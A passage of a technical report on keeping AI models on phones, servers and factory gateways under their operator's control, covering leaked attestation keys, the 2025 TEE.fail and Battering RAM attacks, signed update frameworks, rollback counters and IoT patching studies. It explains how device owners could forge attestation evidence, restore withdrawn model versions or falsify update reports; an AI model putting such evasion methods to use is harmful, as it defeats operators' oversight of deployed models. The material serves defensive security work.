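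Finally, the verifier has to fetch the new list. Google lets verifiers reuse a saved copy for a limited time, so they don't have to download the list for every certificate. A verifier that never refreshes its copy will go on accepting the leaked key.

Revocation doesn't reverse earlier decisions either. If an operator sends its weights to an altered phone on Monday and Google revokes the key on Thursday, the phone still has the weights. An operator that kept the certificates could compare them with the updated revocation list to find which of its decisions depended on the leaked key. It still couldn't tell from the key which of those phones were altered and which were honest owners' phones from the same batch.

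### Why oversight suffers most

A-SIT Plus expects leaked keys to have "surprisingly little security impact" in most deployments. Criminals who spread fake banking apps would need a steady supply of keys that Google had not yet revoked, and phishing is cheaper. A leaked key might help someone attack a particular victim, but attestation alone would not stop an attacker skilled enough to take over devices. The keys are most useful to people who want a device they control to pass a check it should fail. A-SIT Plus therefore concludes that the main harm falls on services that use attestation as an "integrity gate", which admits only devices that pass.

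An operator that uses attestation for oversight is running such a gate, but A-SIT Plus's reassurance applies much less to this operator than to a bank. A bank mostly wants to protect customers from thieves, and few customers want to help a thief deceive the bank. An operator checking whether anyone has removed a model's limits may be checking on the device's owner, who has the device, plenty of time and a reason to cheat.

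A-SIT Plus bases this judgement on attackers' costs, not on a count of incidents. It also sells attestation services, but a company that does so would gain more from exaggerating the danger than from playing it down. Its distinction seems right, although nobody has measured the harm on either side.

Some people use leaked keys without wanting to misuse a model. A-SIT Plus counts people who tinker with their own phones among the users of leaked keys, and some of them may only want an app to work on their preferred operating system. Rejecting alternative systems gives these people a reason to look for leaked keys, so an operator that accepts trustworthy ones, such as GrapheneOS, may receive fewer forged certificates.

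### Keys that arrive over the network

Google responded to the leaks with remote key provisioning. The protected hardware in each phone holds a secret unique to that phone, and the manufacturer gives Google only a matching public key. The hardware creates its own attestation keys and requests certificates for them from Google's server, signing the request so the server can identify the phone. The server returns short-lived certificates. To protect privacy, the phone uses a different attestation key for each app.

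No factory handles a private attestation key under this system, so a careless factory cannot leak one. Google states that leaks of attestation keys affect only the older system. In *Upgrading Android Attestation*, Bires (2022) also gave recovery from known vulnerabilities as an aim. Certificates lasted up to two months in 2022, and by August 2026 phones were replacing their keys every 14 days. If Google learns that a phone is compromised, it can stop certifying new keys for that phone or revoke only its key, and owners of other phones won't notice.

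Remote provisioning is valuable because it prevents one careless manufacturer from leaking a key that 100,000 phones share, but it doesn't stop malware that controls a phone from using the phone's keys without extracting them.

It is unclear which Android phones support remote key provisioning, because sources disagree about when it became mandatory. Google's *Remote Key Provisioning* dates the system to Android 12, and XDA Developers reported that Google would require it from Android 13. Google's current policy describes support as optional even in Android 15, but A-SIT Plus says that Android 15 requires it. The exception is phones that launch with Android 16, which support no other method.

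In early December 2025, Android 16 ran on 7.5% of Android devices, according to Android Authority's *Android 16 is off to a strong start* (2026). Some of those devices had upgraded from an older version, so phones sold with remote provisioning as their only option made up less than 7.5%. That share will have grown in the year since. Many phones that launched with Android 12 to 15 also use remotely provisioned keys, and according to Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?*, most modern Android devices do.

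An operator that accepts a wide range of phones should still expect to see factory keys, because phones built with these keys cannot replace them. A-SIT Plus thinks it can be reasonable for services with stricter needs to require remote provisioning. Such a service would turn away many working phones whose keys have never leaked.

### The physical attacks of 2025

Poor handling caused the Android leaks, but server processors have failed even when nobody mishandled a key. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), a defensive paper from the Japanese company Acompany, discusses TEE.fail and Battering RAM, two attacks that researchers disclosed in 2025. Both exposed secrets inside the trusted execution environments of servers. On Intel's designs, these secrets can include the attestation key, which an attacker can use to sign false evidence.

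Both attacks exploited the way the processors encrypted protected memory. Under a given key, identical data at the same address always produced the same ciphertext. This repetition can reveal information about the data even if the cipher is unbroken.

Encryption can avoid this by giving a different result each time the processor writes to memory. An older Intel design for consumer computers did so and resisted this kind of attack, but Intel has discontinued it, partly because of its performance. Fixing the weakness in current designs requires new hardware, and as of 2026 Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for that.

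Both attacks require physical access to the machine, as Sakurai notes, and the chipmakers relied on this point in their responses. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that such attacks are outside the scope of its protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no fix. SecurityWeek reported that when Battering RAM became public, Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically, and the researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update could remove the flaw.

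Intel did act against one part of TEE.fail, a demonstration that used a genuine Intel key to produce false evidence. Twelve days after its announcement, Intel told verifiers to fetch a revocation list updated on 9 November 2025 so that they would reject this evidence. The demonstration's sample checking tool still accepted it because it used an old saved copy of the list. Android verifiers face the same risk if they don't refresh their lists.

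According to SecurityWeek, TEE.fail also undermined attestation for NVIDIA's graphics processors, because that attestation depends on the protected virtual machine that the attack exposed. The attack affects records of how someone made or tested a model, such as those that PAL\*M produces on an Intel server with an NVIDIA chip. PAL\*M doesn't cover physical attacks, so a verifier relying on its records needs to know who could physically access the server.

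Chipmakers have sometimes responded differently to attackers with physical access. In August 2026, AMD disclosed in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) that an attacker might be able to run unauthorised code on the small security processor inside its chips. AMD considered this outside its threat model too, but supplied fixes anyway. They reached the embedded versions of the chips, which manufacturers build into other equipment, roughly two to five months after they reached the matching server versions.

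In March 2026, a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies announced the extraction of a key from a processor in Gemini Lake, an Intel family for inexpensive computers. Intel (2026) replied that the researcher had earlier described testing machines to which they had physical access. Those machines lacked the latest fixes and Intel's recommended configuration, and Intel traced the result to flaws it had already addressed.

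| Case | Guarantee that failed | Products affected | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Secrecy of protected memory | Intel and AMD server processors | Out of scope, and no update can fix it |
| TEE.fail | Secrecy of protected memory and, on Intel's designs, of the attestation key | Several generations of Intel Xeon and AMD servers with protected virtual machines | Out of scope. AMD plans no fix, and Intel updated its revocation list |
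| AMD security processor | Control over the code that the security processor runs | AMD server and embedded processors | Out of scope, but AMD supplied fixes |
| Gemini Lake | Secrecy of a processor key, according to the researcher | An Intel family for inexpensive computers | Intel attributes the result to earlier flaws it had addressed |

Even a server processor's proof that it has been updated has not always been reliable. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) reports that researchers have shown an attacker could forge evidence of the firmware version on some older AMD processors, and that a patch exists for the first flaw involved.

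### Vouching for the building

If an attacker must have physical possession of the machine, a verifier can check who has custody of it. Under Sakurai's proposal, an organisation signs a certificate for each of its processors that contains the processor's unique identifier. The verifier first checks the processor's ordinary evidence, then checks that the identifier in it matches the one in the certificate. An attacker who copied the certificate and presented it with evidence from a different machine would fail the second check. The organisation can revoke a certificate when it sells the machine, without waiting for the chipmaker.

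The extra check added only a little over 5 milliseconds in tests on two Intel designs. Sakurai also tested the method with evidence for Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, but had to use an emulator because no production hardware was available.

Intel has proposed something similar for its own servers. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The Proof of Cloud Alliance has a scheme that concerns location more directly, in which several organisations jointly keep a public register linking processors to physical sites. Sakurai describes the scheme's checks as costly. They include members witnessing a machine in person and a majority vote before it joins the register.

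None of these remedies makes the hardware harder to attack. Their value depends on the named organisation keeping attackers away from the machine, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. That assumption is reasonable for a cloud company with guards and locked halls.

Certifying who has a device does not protect a phone or car whose owner may want to alter it. A certificate could truthfully state that a car belongs to a particular driver, but if the carmaker is worried about that driver, the certificate confirms that the likely attacker has the car. Moving the car to a guarded building would solve the problem, but it would take the car away from its owner.

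A managed fleet falls somewhere between the cloud company and the car. A factory could sensibly certify that a gateway in a locked control room is secure, at least against outsiders. The same certificate would be weaker evidence for a delivery robot on the pavement or a gateway in an unattended roadside cabinet, because it identifies the organisation that manages a machine but not the machine's current location. If someone steals a gateway, its certificate stays valid until the factory notices and revokes it.

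Intel, AMD and NVIDIA nevertheless all emphasise that this kind of hardware suits servers at the network's edge, where physical access is a leading threat, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an Ars Technica article from October 2025. One security veteran quoted there found it surprising that Intel and AMD would treat physical access as out of scope "when it's the entire point". The companies did publish the limits of their protection, but a buyer who read only the marketing could easily miss them. An operator placing a server in a shop or a roadside cabinet should check the published threat model before relying on the server's evidence.

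### Servers are not phones

The 2025 attacks, including TEE.fail, depended on how particular Intel and AMD processors encrypt their memory, so they don't show that phone attestation is broken too. TrustZone doesn't require a phone to encrypt its memory, and the server attacks have no direct counterpart on a phone that leaves it unencrypted. That doesn't make the phone safer, because its maker may have left out a protection that the server chip makers at least tried to provide. Someone would have to test the phone's own hardware to find out whether its attestation can be broken.

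Some Android phones keep attestation keys in StrongBox, a separate security chip, instead of in the main processor. Specialist vendors design these chips to resist physical attacks, and Google requires an independent evaluation of them. An operator therefore has more reason to trust a key in StrongBox than one in ordinary protected memory, although an evaluation covers only the attacks the evaluators considered.

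The chip protects the key but not the AI model. A language model is far too large to fit inside the chip, so the weights and the user's data are in the phone's main memory while the model runs. An operator could have good reason to believe that a signature came from a particular kind of chip, but much less reason to believe that nobody had read or changed the model.

### One device or the whole fleet

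An operator can cope with one compromised device more easily than with a flaw common to all of them, and the cases above differ greatly in how many devices they affect. Stealing attestation keys from servers takes physical access to each server. A leaked factory key avoids that effort, because a single copy casts doubt on the evidence from at least 100,000 phones.

However, one successful attack can affect the evidence from many machines. A person who extracts a key from one server can use it to sign false evidence for altered machines elsewhere until verifiers reject that key. The operator of a managed fleet has some defence, since it can list the key of each machine it owns and investigate if one appears in two places. An operator dealing with consumer phones usually cannot do this, because Google deliberately makes it hard to recognise the same phone twice, to stop companies tracking phone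 owners.

The cost of recovery differs as well:

| What went wrong | Evidence in doubt | Effect of revoking trust |
|---|---|---|
| A shared factory key leaked | Every phone in the batch | Unaltered phones in the batch fail too |
| A key unique to one device leaked | Any evidence signed with that key | Only that device has to be replaced or given a new key |
| A flaw exposed the root of trust in a chip design | Potentially every device with that design | Depends on whether the hardware allows a new secret |

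The failure in the bottom row is the most serious for equipment that stays in use for many years. *T-Edge* (2024), a study of trusted computing on edge hardware, explains that if a flaw affects only the start-up software, the operator can load a new version, and the device will derive a new attestation key from it. If the root of trust itself is compromised, recovery depends on how the chip stores its secret. Some devices keep the secret in battery-backed memory, which the manufacturer's service can erase and rewrite, in some cases remotely. Others burn it permanently into the chip. If the designers left no room for a second secret, nobody can revoke the first, and the only remedy is to replace the hardware.

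Before a factory signs a contract for gateways meant to last ten years, it should therefore ask the manufacturer how the chip stores its secret and whether anyone can replace that secret.

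## Delivering updates and blocking old versions

A factory gateway that stays in service for ten years will outlast many versions of its model. Each new version has to reach the gateway intact, and the gateway has to reject versions that the operator has withdrawn. Three published designs for software updates cover most of what this requires.

The Update Framework, or TUF, grew out of research on security flaws in the tools that install Linux software. It divides signing among several keys, so that one stolen key does less damage. Uptane uses the same division for cars, which contain many small computers. The IETF's SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things) documents define a manifest, a signed file that describes an update and lists the steps for installing it. The manifest format is still a draft. *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)*, the working group's list of documents,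 shows the June 2026 version waiting for publication until a document it refers to is ready.

All three deal with software in general and treat a model like any other file. This works well for delivering a new version, but less well for judging whether it is any good.

### One update, step by step

Suppose a factory's maintenance assistant sometimes recommends the wrong lubricant, and the operator has trained a corrected model for its 2,000 gateways.

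The operator builds the new file and signs it, which stops an outsider from passing off another model as the operator's. The signature doesn't protect against changes made to the file before signing. IETF's *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things* warns that keeping the signing key in a special hardware module is not enough if a networked server can request signatures from the module, because an intruder on that server can request them too. For large fleets and critical devices, it recommends preparing manifests on a protected machine, such as one with no network connection.

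TUF limits the damage from a stolen key by limiting each key to one task. Root keys determine which other keys are trusted. Targets keys sign the hashes of the files, snapshot keys sign a list of which versions belong together, and a timestamp key regularly signs a statement of what is newest. The timestamp key has to be online because an automated process uses it, but someone who steals it still can't sign a model. Uptane adds a second server. People control the Image repository, which holds the files, while a mostly automated Director specifies which files each car should install. The car's main computer accepts a file only if the signed descriptions from both servers match, so an attacker has to take over both.

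The gateway then processes the manifest in the order set out in *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format for the Software Updates* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026). It verifies the manifest's signature, checks that the update is meant for this type of device, fetches the file, installs it and verifies the result. The check on device type prevents the gateway from installing a genuine file for different hardware, which could leave the gateway unable to start.

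The operator then releases the update to a small share of the fleet, to limit the harm from any fault its tests missed. Uptane comes closest to supporting this because its Director can select different files for each vehicle, but it leaves the operator to decide which vehicles get which files. A larger first group is more likely to reveal rare faults. If a fault stops one gateway in 50, a random group of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one failure. If it stops one in 1,000, the group would need about 3,000 gateways for the same chance, which is more than this operator owns.

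Each gateway writes the new model into spare storage while the old one keeps running, so the gateway still has a working model if the power fails halfway through. Moran and colleagues also require that a device can resume or repeat an interrupted update, for example by keeping a journal of completed steps.

Before switching to a new model, the gateway checks the file's hash, starts the model and runs a few prompts with known answers. Starting the model and running the prompts catches a file that arrived intact but doesn't run on this device. The gateway then switches the model, its adapter and its templates together, because switching only some of them could leave it with genuine files that don't work together. Uptane calls it a mix-and-match attack when someone causes this deliberately.

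Finally, the gateway reports its new version so that the operator doesn't have to assume every device has the fix. It also raises a counter that blocks the old version.

### What is different about a model

A model update can be much larger than ordinary firmware for a small device. PrismML's phone model is 3.9 GB, which takes about ten minutes to download at 50 megabits per second and almost nine hours at 1 megabit per second, a speed a gateway might get on a weak cellular connection. Storing both the old and new versions takes 7.8 GB. A device without that much space has to delete the old model first, so it can't switch back to it if the new one fails. Uptane recommends that a car computer without room for both versions store a backup elsewhere, such as on the car's main computer.

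Long downloads also make it harder to detect an attacker who slows an update almost to a stop without breaking the connection. Uptane requires each computer to monitor its download speed to catch this attack, but when a download takes nine hours, it is hard to set a threshold that separates an attack from a bad signal.

An operator can save data by sending only the changed parts of a file, called a delta. A delta works well for a new system prompt or adapter, but it saves little when retraining changes most of the weights. The device must also apply the delta to the exact file it was made from, so the IETF document requires the manifest to include that file's hash.

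The factory's gateways may use several kinds of chip, and each kind needs its own version of the model. Each version is a separate file that needs its own hash and tests, and a device type in its manifest. One correction to the lubricant advice can require five releases, and gateways with the least common chip will probably wait longest for it.

The hardest problem is that a corrected model can get worse at something else. The new version might recommend the right lubricant but start confusing two units of pressure. Nothing crashes, and the hash and signature are valid. Suppose the share of wrong answers about pressure rises from 2% to 3%. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the change), the operator would need about 3,800 graded answers from each version to notice. The first group of gateways won't supply those because nobody on the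 factory floor grades answers.

So the operator has to test for this on each task separately before release, because an average can hide a drop in one of them. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends testing AI in simulated or controlled environments before it goes live, including under abnormal and hostile conditions.

Compression hurt tool calling in PrismML's phone model, and it could also weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. If the operator doesn't repeat its safety tests on the compressed file for each chip after each update, it is relying on results for a model that its devices don't run. Repeating the tests is expensive, which is a good reason to support fewer versions.

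The device's owner may also want to approve updates. The IETF document describes a manufacturer's update that removes a feature the owner bought the device for and that a safety-critical system depends on. It treats installation without the owner's approval as a separate threat, which a device can prevent by requiring a second signature from the owner. A hospital could then test a new X-ray model on its own images before signing, but an urgent security fix would also have to wait for the hospital to sign.

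### How a counter blocks an old version

Rollback means loading an old, validly signed version after a newer one has replaced it. For example, if a carmaker adds a limit to its driving model, a driver who kept a copy of the earlier version could try to reinstall it.

To prevent this, the operator gives each version a number, and the device stores the highest number it has accepted. OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for Arm's secure world, does this for trusted applications. Before loading one at Android's request, OP-TEE checks its signature and compares its version number with the stored number. It rejects an application with a lower number and accepts one with an equal or higher number. If the number is higher, OP-TEE also raises the stored number to match.

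The stored number needs protection too, or an attacker could restore an old copy of it along with the old program. OP-TEE can keep it in an area of the phone's storage that can be changed only with a secret key, which Android doesn't have.

A counter is less useful on a device that has been offline for a long time. Suppose a gateway is running version 2, the newest version is 5, and version 4 has a known flaw. An attacker can send the gateway version 4, which it will accept because 4 is higher than 2. The IETF document addresses this by putting an expiry date in the manifest, which works only if the device has a trustworthy clock. If the attacker is the device's owner, the device may have to confirm online that the update is current. The last version before a manufacturer ends support should have no expiry date.

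An attacker can also block updates by raising the recorded version numbers so high that the device treats every later genuine update as old and refuses it. TUF calls this a fast-forward attack.

### What phones did with their counters

The best evidence on whether manufacturers use these counters is now dated. *Spill the TeA* (Busch, Mao and Payer, 2024) collected 1,330 firmware images for 51 phone models from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Transsion. The images contained 35,541 copies of 293 distinct trusted applications. The study then matched these with 37 publicly known vulnerabilities.

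The study found 2,582 cases of exposure to rollback. Of these, 265 were still open on the latest firmware, across 29 of the 51 models. Manufacturers had usually fixed the flaw in the current version but had not blocked the old one. Across the whole collection, a raised counter blocked a vulnerable version in only 22 cases, on average 99 days after the flaw became public. Of the five companies, only Samsung raised its counters. BeanPod, one of the secure-world systems, had no place for a counter in its file format.

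Removing a trusted application didn't help either. A phone could still load a discontinued one from older firmware if nobody had raised its counter.

To test whether this mattered in practice, Busch and colleagues tried loading old versions on four fully updated phones on which they already had complete control of Android. They succeeded on all four, and on a Samsung Galaxy S10 and a Xiaomi Redmi 9A they then took control of a trusted application. On the S10, the counter worked for the one application where Samsung had raised it, and the old version failed to load.

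Samsung confirmed that it applies rollback prevention to phones released after the Galaxy S22. It said the change required a huge update, including to internal infrastructure, and that it could not bring it to the phones in the researchers' report. Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and the chipmaker MediaTek had not answered the researchers' questions when the paper came out.

The four test phones ran firmware from 2022 and early 2023. Busch and colleagues put the average life of a smartphone at two and a half to three years, so owners have probably replaced many of the phones the researchers counted. The totals are therefore a poor guide to phones on sale in late 2026. Samsung's newer models should be better protected, and Google had already started building trusted applications into the signed firmware with the Pixel 6, so nobody can load an old one separately. For other makes, an operator that depends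 on a trusted application should ask whether the application has a counter and when the manufacturer last raised it.

Raising a counter on only some products can also reveal a flaw to attackers. After a critical flaw in a video-protection program, Samsung raised the counter on the Galaxy A10 but not on the S10, A40 or S20, which used the same code. Anyone comparing the firmware could guess from the new number that the old version was worth attacking, and the other three phones would still load it. An operator with a separate AI model for each chip could make the same mistake by fixing the newest devices first. Samsung later began raising its counters regularly, so that a single increase reveals much less.

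### Keeping a way back

A counter that stops an attacker from restoring an old version also stops the operator from doing so. Suppose a hospital updates its mobile X-ray unit and finds two days later that the new model misses collapsed lungs in images from one type of detector. If the unit has already raised its counter, it will reject the old model.

One solution is to wait before raising the counter. Moran and colleagues let a device fall back to its next most recent valid version if the newest one fails, for example by crashing, and leave the policy to whoever builds the device. They add that trusted execution environments may need to stop instead of going back. If the X-ray unit waited a week before raising its counter, the hospital could restore the old model during that week, but so could an intruder. With automatic fallback, an attacker who can make the new version crash may also get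 the old one back. Automatic fallback wouldn't have helped this hospital anyway, because the new model never crashed. OP-TEE allows no trial period because it raises the stored number as soon as it accepts a newer program.

The alternative is to reissue the old model under a higher version number. The device then treats it as an update, and the counter never goes down. Uptane's deployment guidance, under *exceptional operations*, describes this method as preferable but more cumbersome. Someone has to sign the new number with keys kept offline, so an intruder who controls only the Director can't do it. The hospital needs to know whether the manufacturer can produce that signature at any hour, because it has to rely on its fallback until the signature arrives.

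How long the operator should allow a return to the old version depends on why they replaced it. If the old model was only less accurate, waiting a few weeks before raising the counter to block it does little harm. If people can exploit a flaw in it, the operator should block it quickly and accept that they may have to switch the feature off if the new version is faulty. Model updates often combine a safety fix and general improvements in one set of weights. Releasing the safety fix separately, where possible, would give the operator less reason to worry about blocking the previous version.

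### Confirming that the update is there

The operator can tell from its server which devices downloaded the new model, but must rely on the devices' own reports to learn which ones installed it. An owner who wants to keep the old model has a reason to falsify those reports.

Under Uptane, each computer in a car signs a report with the name, length and hash of its installed software. The report also includes a number that changes with every update cycle, so nobody can reuse an old report. The Director compares the reports with its inventory of the car's computers and their keys. This exposes a missing computer or a report signed with the wrong key. It can also raise a false alarm when a mechanic installs a legitimate replacement part, because the part has a new key. But an attacker who controls a computer and can use its key can report a false hash with a valid signature.

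SUIT tries to close this gap by combining update reports with remote attestation. *Secure Reporting of SUIT Update Status* (Moran and Birkholz, 2026) defines a report that identifies the manifest, gives the result and records any failed checks. The verifier works through its own copy of the manifest to check whether the report matches. A successful update may produce almost no records, so a false report of success would be easy to write. Moran and Birkholz therefore allow a report to count as attestation evidence only if the device also measures the software that carried out the update, the software that wrote the report, and the bootloader and operating system underneath. The IETF's steering group approved an earlier version of the document as a proposed standard in December 2025 (IESG, *Protocol Action*, 2025).

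A device may have to sign its report just before it starts the new software, so the report can't confirm that the software will run. The format has a special value to indicate that the start is pending. An operator that counted such reports as successes would overestimate how many devices had the fix.

Even a truthful report describes only the installation. Someone could swap the model the next day, so the operator still needs fresh attestation that covers the loaded weights.

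An attacker who controls the gateway's network connection can block both the update and the report. TUF requires the software on the device to detect when it can't get updates, but the operator may never receive the gateway's warning. The operator should therefore list each gateway as running the old model until valid evidence shows that it has the new one.

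## What the record of IoT patching shows

Researchers have measured for years whether updates reach scattered devices, though mostly for older kinds of equipment than edge AI. Much of their work covers the Internet of Things (IoT), everyday devices with a network connection, such as cameras, routers, televisions and printers. Like many devices that run AI models, these have many different owners, and some have no screen to show an update reminder.

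In 2016, malicious software called Mirai took over neglected IoT devices and used them to flood websites with traffic. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, traced seven months of its growth, to a peak of 600,000 infections. In September 2016, Mirai temporarily crippled several high-profile services, according to Bursztein, in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. But it got into many devices through weak passwords, which owners could have changed without an update, so the number of infections is a poor measure of how many devices had missed a fix.

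### How old the software is

In *A Large-Scale Analysis of IoT Firmware Version Distribution in the Wild*, Ebbers (2023) identified the version of the firmware (built-in software) on 1.06 million devices that anyone could reach over the internet. Ebbers did this using the source code of the web page for changing each device's settings. Only 2.45% of the devices ran the latest version their manufacturer offered, and the installed versions were 19.2 months old on average.

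A device whose settings page is open to the whole internet probably has a less careful owner than most, so the true share of up-to-date devices may be higher, though it would have to be many times higher to be reassuring.

Ebbers later analysed data from October 2015 to November 2021. According to *Smart speakers, wearables and sensors*, a press release from Fraunhofer ISI, the research institute where Ebbers works, firmware at the end of 2021 was 689 days old in Germany and 930 days old across the EU. The release's headline figure of 52 billion devices must count the same devices many times, and only 175 million of them yielded usable information. The release also says that devices got older in 28 of 35 "EU member states" after the EU's data protection law took effect, but the EU has 27 members.

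Internet scans miss most home devices because they sit behind a router. Prakash, Xie and Huang (2022), in *Software Update Practices on Smart Home IoT Devices*, instead used traffic that volunteers recorded on their home networks between April 2019 and October 2021. Some devices send a server the name and version of a software component when they contact it, and the researchers looked for four common components. They found them on 23,837 devices in 4,562 homes. Only 359 of those devices appeared to be IoT equipment, and none of the 359 reported the latest version.

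Prakash and colleagues conclude that IoT devices are worse maintained than computers and phones. For cURL, a component that transfers data over the internet, this depends partly on leaving out Samsung's SmartThings devices, which were numerous and only six releases behind. Those devices then kept the same release for more than 20 months, so a large manufacturer is no guarantee of frequent updates. (An old version number doesn't always mean an open flaw, because a maker can repair an old version without renumbering it.)

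*All Things Considered* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2019), the largest study of homes, measured exposure rather than age. It used scans that customers of the antivirus company Avast ran on their home networks in December 2018, covering 83 million devices in 15.5 million homes. The scanner tried about 200 common passwords and checked for about 50 known vulnerabilities. It found at least one vulnerability in about 47% of homes.

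Password strength varied widely by region, even for one manufacturer. About 17% of the TP-Link routers in North America had a guessable administrator password, compared with 49% in Eastern Europe. For firmware, Ebbers found that the manufacturer and the type of device mattered more than the country. This may be because passwords depend on local habits and on whoever installs the router, while firmware depends mostly on the company that writes it.

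All of these IoT measurements end in 2021 or earlier, so manufacturers may have improved since.

### Why a device misses a fix

An outdated device may have any of these problems:

- The maker never produced a fix.
- The maker produced one, but it never reached the device.
- The owner could have installed it and did not.
- The device was switched off or offline.
- The maker had stopped supporting the device.

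The right remedy depends on why a device is unpatched. Reminding the owner doesn't help if there is no fix to install, and a faster download server can't update a camera that is switched off.

Studies of makers' firmware files give the clearest evidence of a problem that owners can't solve. *AutoFirm* (2024) searched about 6,900 files for libraries, the ready-made pieces of software that makers build into their own. It found that for 80% of these libraries, makers took more than two years to move to a newer version. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2022) found that third-party components in firmware were five years behind on average. An owner who installed every update on the day it came out would still have had the old components.

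Phones do better, but their fixes also pass through several organisations. Android uses the Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system. When Linux developers fix a flaw, Google merges the fix into its own shared versions of the kernel, and the phone's maker then builds it into new firmware. The original fix is public from the start, so attackers can study it before phones receive it.

*Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) tracked the fixes for 17 kernel flaws that an ordinary Android app could exploit. When a fix reached one of Google's shared kernel versions during the study, it took a median of 21.5 days. The median rises to at least 71.4 days when versions still without the fix are included. The fixes took a median of 181 days to reach the firmware of Google's Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones.

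That last figure comes from only eight combinations of flaw and phone. It leaves out fixes that hadn't arrived by the end of the study, so the typical wait may be longer. However, the researchers chose flaws they had managed to exploit, which may not be typical of all kernel flaws. Google's Pixel firmware images also suggest that fixes arrive late, since 64.1% of them contained at least one of the 17 flaws that was already public when Google released them.

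Part of the problem may be that nobody had flagged the fixes as urgent for Android. Only three of the 17 flaws appeared in Google's Android Security Bulletins during the study. A phone maker that relied on the bulletins to decide what to fix would have missed the other 14.

The best evidence on owners who don't install an available fix comes from self-run AI models. During their year of scans, Xu and colleagues also recorded which version of Ollama each address was running. They examined five vulnerabilities, each fixed in a release that anyone could download. Of the addresses with a vulnerable version at the start, between 0.43% and 2.90% had upgraded by 13 February 2026, depending on the vulnerability. Between 30% and 65% had disappeared, perhaps because the owner had switched the machine off or its address had changed. Of the addresses that remained, fewer than one in ten had upgraded.

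Many of these machines are rented servers, so laptop owners may behave differently. The figures are still striking, because the machines' owners could get the fix without waiting for a manufacturer or phone company.

The table shows how far each study can go in explaining an outdated device.

| Study | What it can show | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| *AutoFirm*; Zhao and colleagues | The maker's own firmware contained old components | Whether owners installed even that firmware |
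| Shehada and Qian | How long a public fix took to enter a phone's firmware | When owners installed it |
| Ebbers | Newer firmware existed, and the device was online | Failed delivery from an owner who didn't act |
| Prakash and colleagues | A device in use had an old component | A slow maker from a slow owner |
| Kumar and colleagues | A home had a known vulnerability or a weak password | Whether any fix existed |
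| Xu and colleagues | A fix was available, and the owner still ran the old version | Neglect from a deliberate choice |

These studies provide little information about offline devices, because scans and traffic recordings detect only equipment that responds or communicates over a network. The end of support is also hard to measure. If a manufacturer stopped supporting a camera in 2018 and the owner had installed the final firmware, a comparison with the latest available version would count the camera as up to date.

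An update channel also can't secure a device that was compromised from the start. In the BADBOX 2.0 case of 2025, attackers had compromised devices before anyone bought them. Checking that such a device runs the maker's newest firmware would not detect the problem if that firmware contained the malicious code.

### Automatic updates and reminders

Research on ordinary computers suggests that operators should rely on owners as little as possible. *Who Patches the Lightning Network?* (2026), a study of software versions in a payment network, reviews this research. One study found that automatic updates largely determine how fast a fix spreads through a population of computers, and another found that the vendor's speed matters more than the user's. After security flaws in the OpenSSL library were announced in 2002, administrators had to act for themselves, and more than two thirds of the affected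 servers were still vulnerable two weeks later.

IoT owners have even less opportunity to act. Prakash and colleagues point out that someone may set up a device through its phone app and never open the app again, so they would not see a notice there. They recommend silent updates, which install without asking, because studies of computer software found these the most effective. They note that some devices may lack the computing power for silent updates, and they had no data on which IoT makers used them.

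Automatic installation shortens only the last part of the delay. If a fix takes 181 days to get into a phone's firmware and the owner waits two weeks to install it, automatic installation would cut the total from 195 days to 181. For most of the IoT devices in the firmware studies, the reduction would be an even smaller share of the delay.

An experiment with Mirai shows that a message to the owner may achieve little. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) ran it with a European internet provider from November 2017 to April 2018 and reported it in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*. They randomly divided 123 customers with an infected device into three groups. The provider emailed one group, quarantined another and told the third nothing for two weeks. Quarantined customers could reach only 41 websites, perhaps including their bank's, and saw a page explaining how to remove the infection.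 They could leave quarantine by submitting a form describing what they had done.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

The email made no detectable difference. Quarantine did, although with about 40 customers in each group the size of its effect is uncertain.

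Restarting a device removes Mirai, which partly explains the high rate among customers who heard nothing. Restarting doesn't fix the weakness that let Mirai in, and vulnerable devices in the researchers' laboratory were reinfected within minutes. Yet of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier in 2017, only five were reinfected in the following five months. Çetin and colleagues looked for an explanation for so few reinfections and found none that satisfied them.

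Their experiment measured the removal of malware, so it doesn't show how many owners updated anything. Tapping "install" is also easier than cleaning an infected camera. But the interviews revealed that many customers ran antivirus software on their computer to remove an infection from some other device. An owner who receives an email about a flaw in a model may similarly not know which of their devices contains it.

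Automatic updates carry their own risk, because a bad one reaches everybody. In the Fraunhofer ISI release, Ebbers asks who would be liable for the damage, and gives the example of a portable heart monitor, where a faulty update could be fatal. This risk is a good reason to release an update to a small group first, but a weaker reason to leave the decision to install it to owners, since most of them can't test a heart monitor's firmware.

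### The case for expecting better from built-in models

A phone's built-in AI model should be easier to keep patched than a cheap camera. Apple or Google trains the model, signs it and controls the software that installs it, so it can release a fix without waiting for another company to notice it. The phone maker also has a reason to keep updating the model, because new assistant features help sell phones. A camera maker may earn nothing more from a customer after the sale.

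Fixes to a model may also avoid some of the delay that Shehada and Qian measured. A kernel fix has to work with a particular phone's drivers and go out in new firmware. If the maker can send the model as a separate file, the maker can correct it without rebuilding the firmware, but still has to test the new model on each kind of chip.

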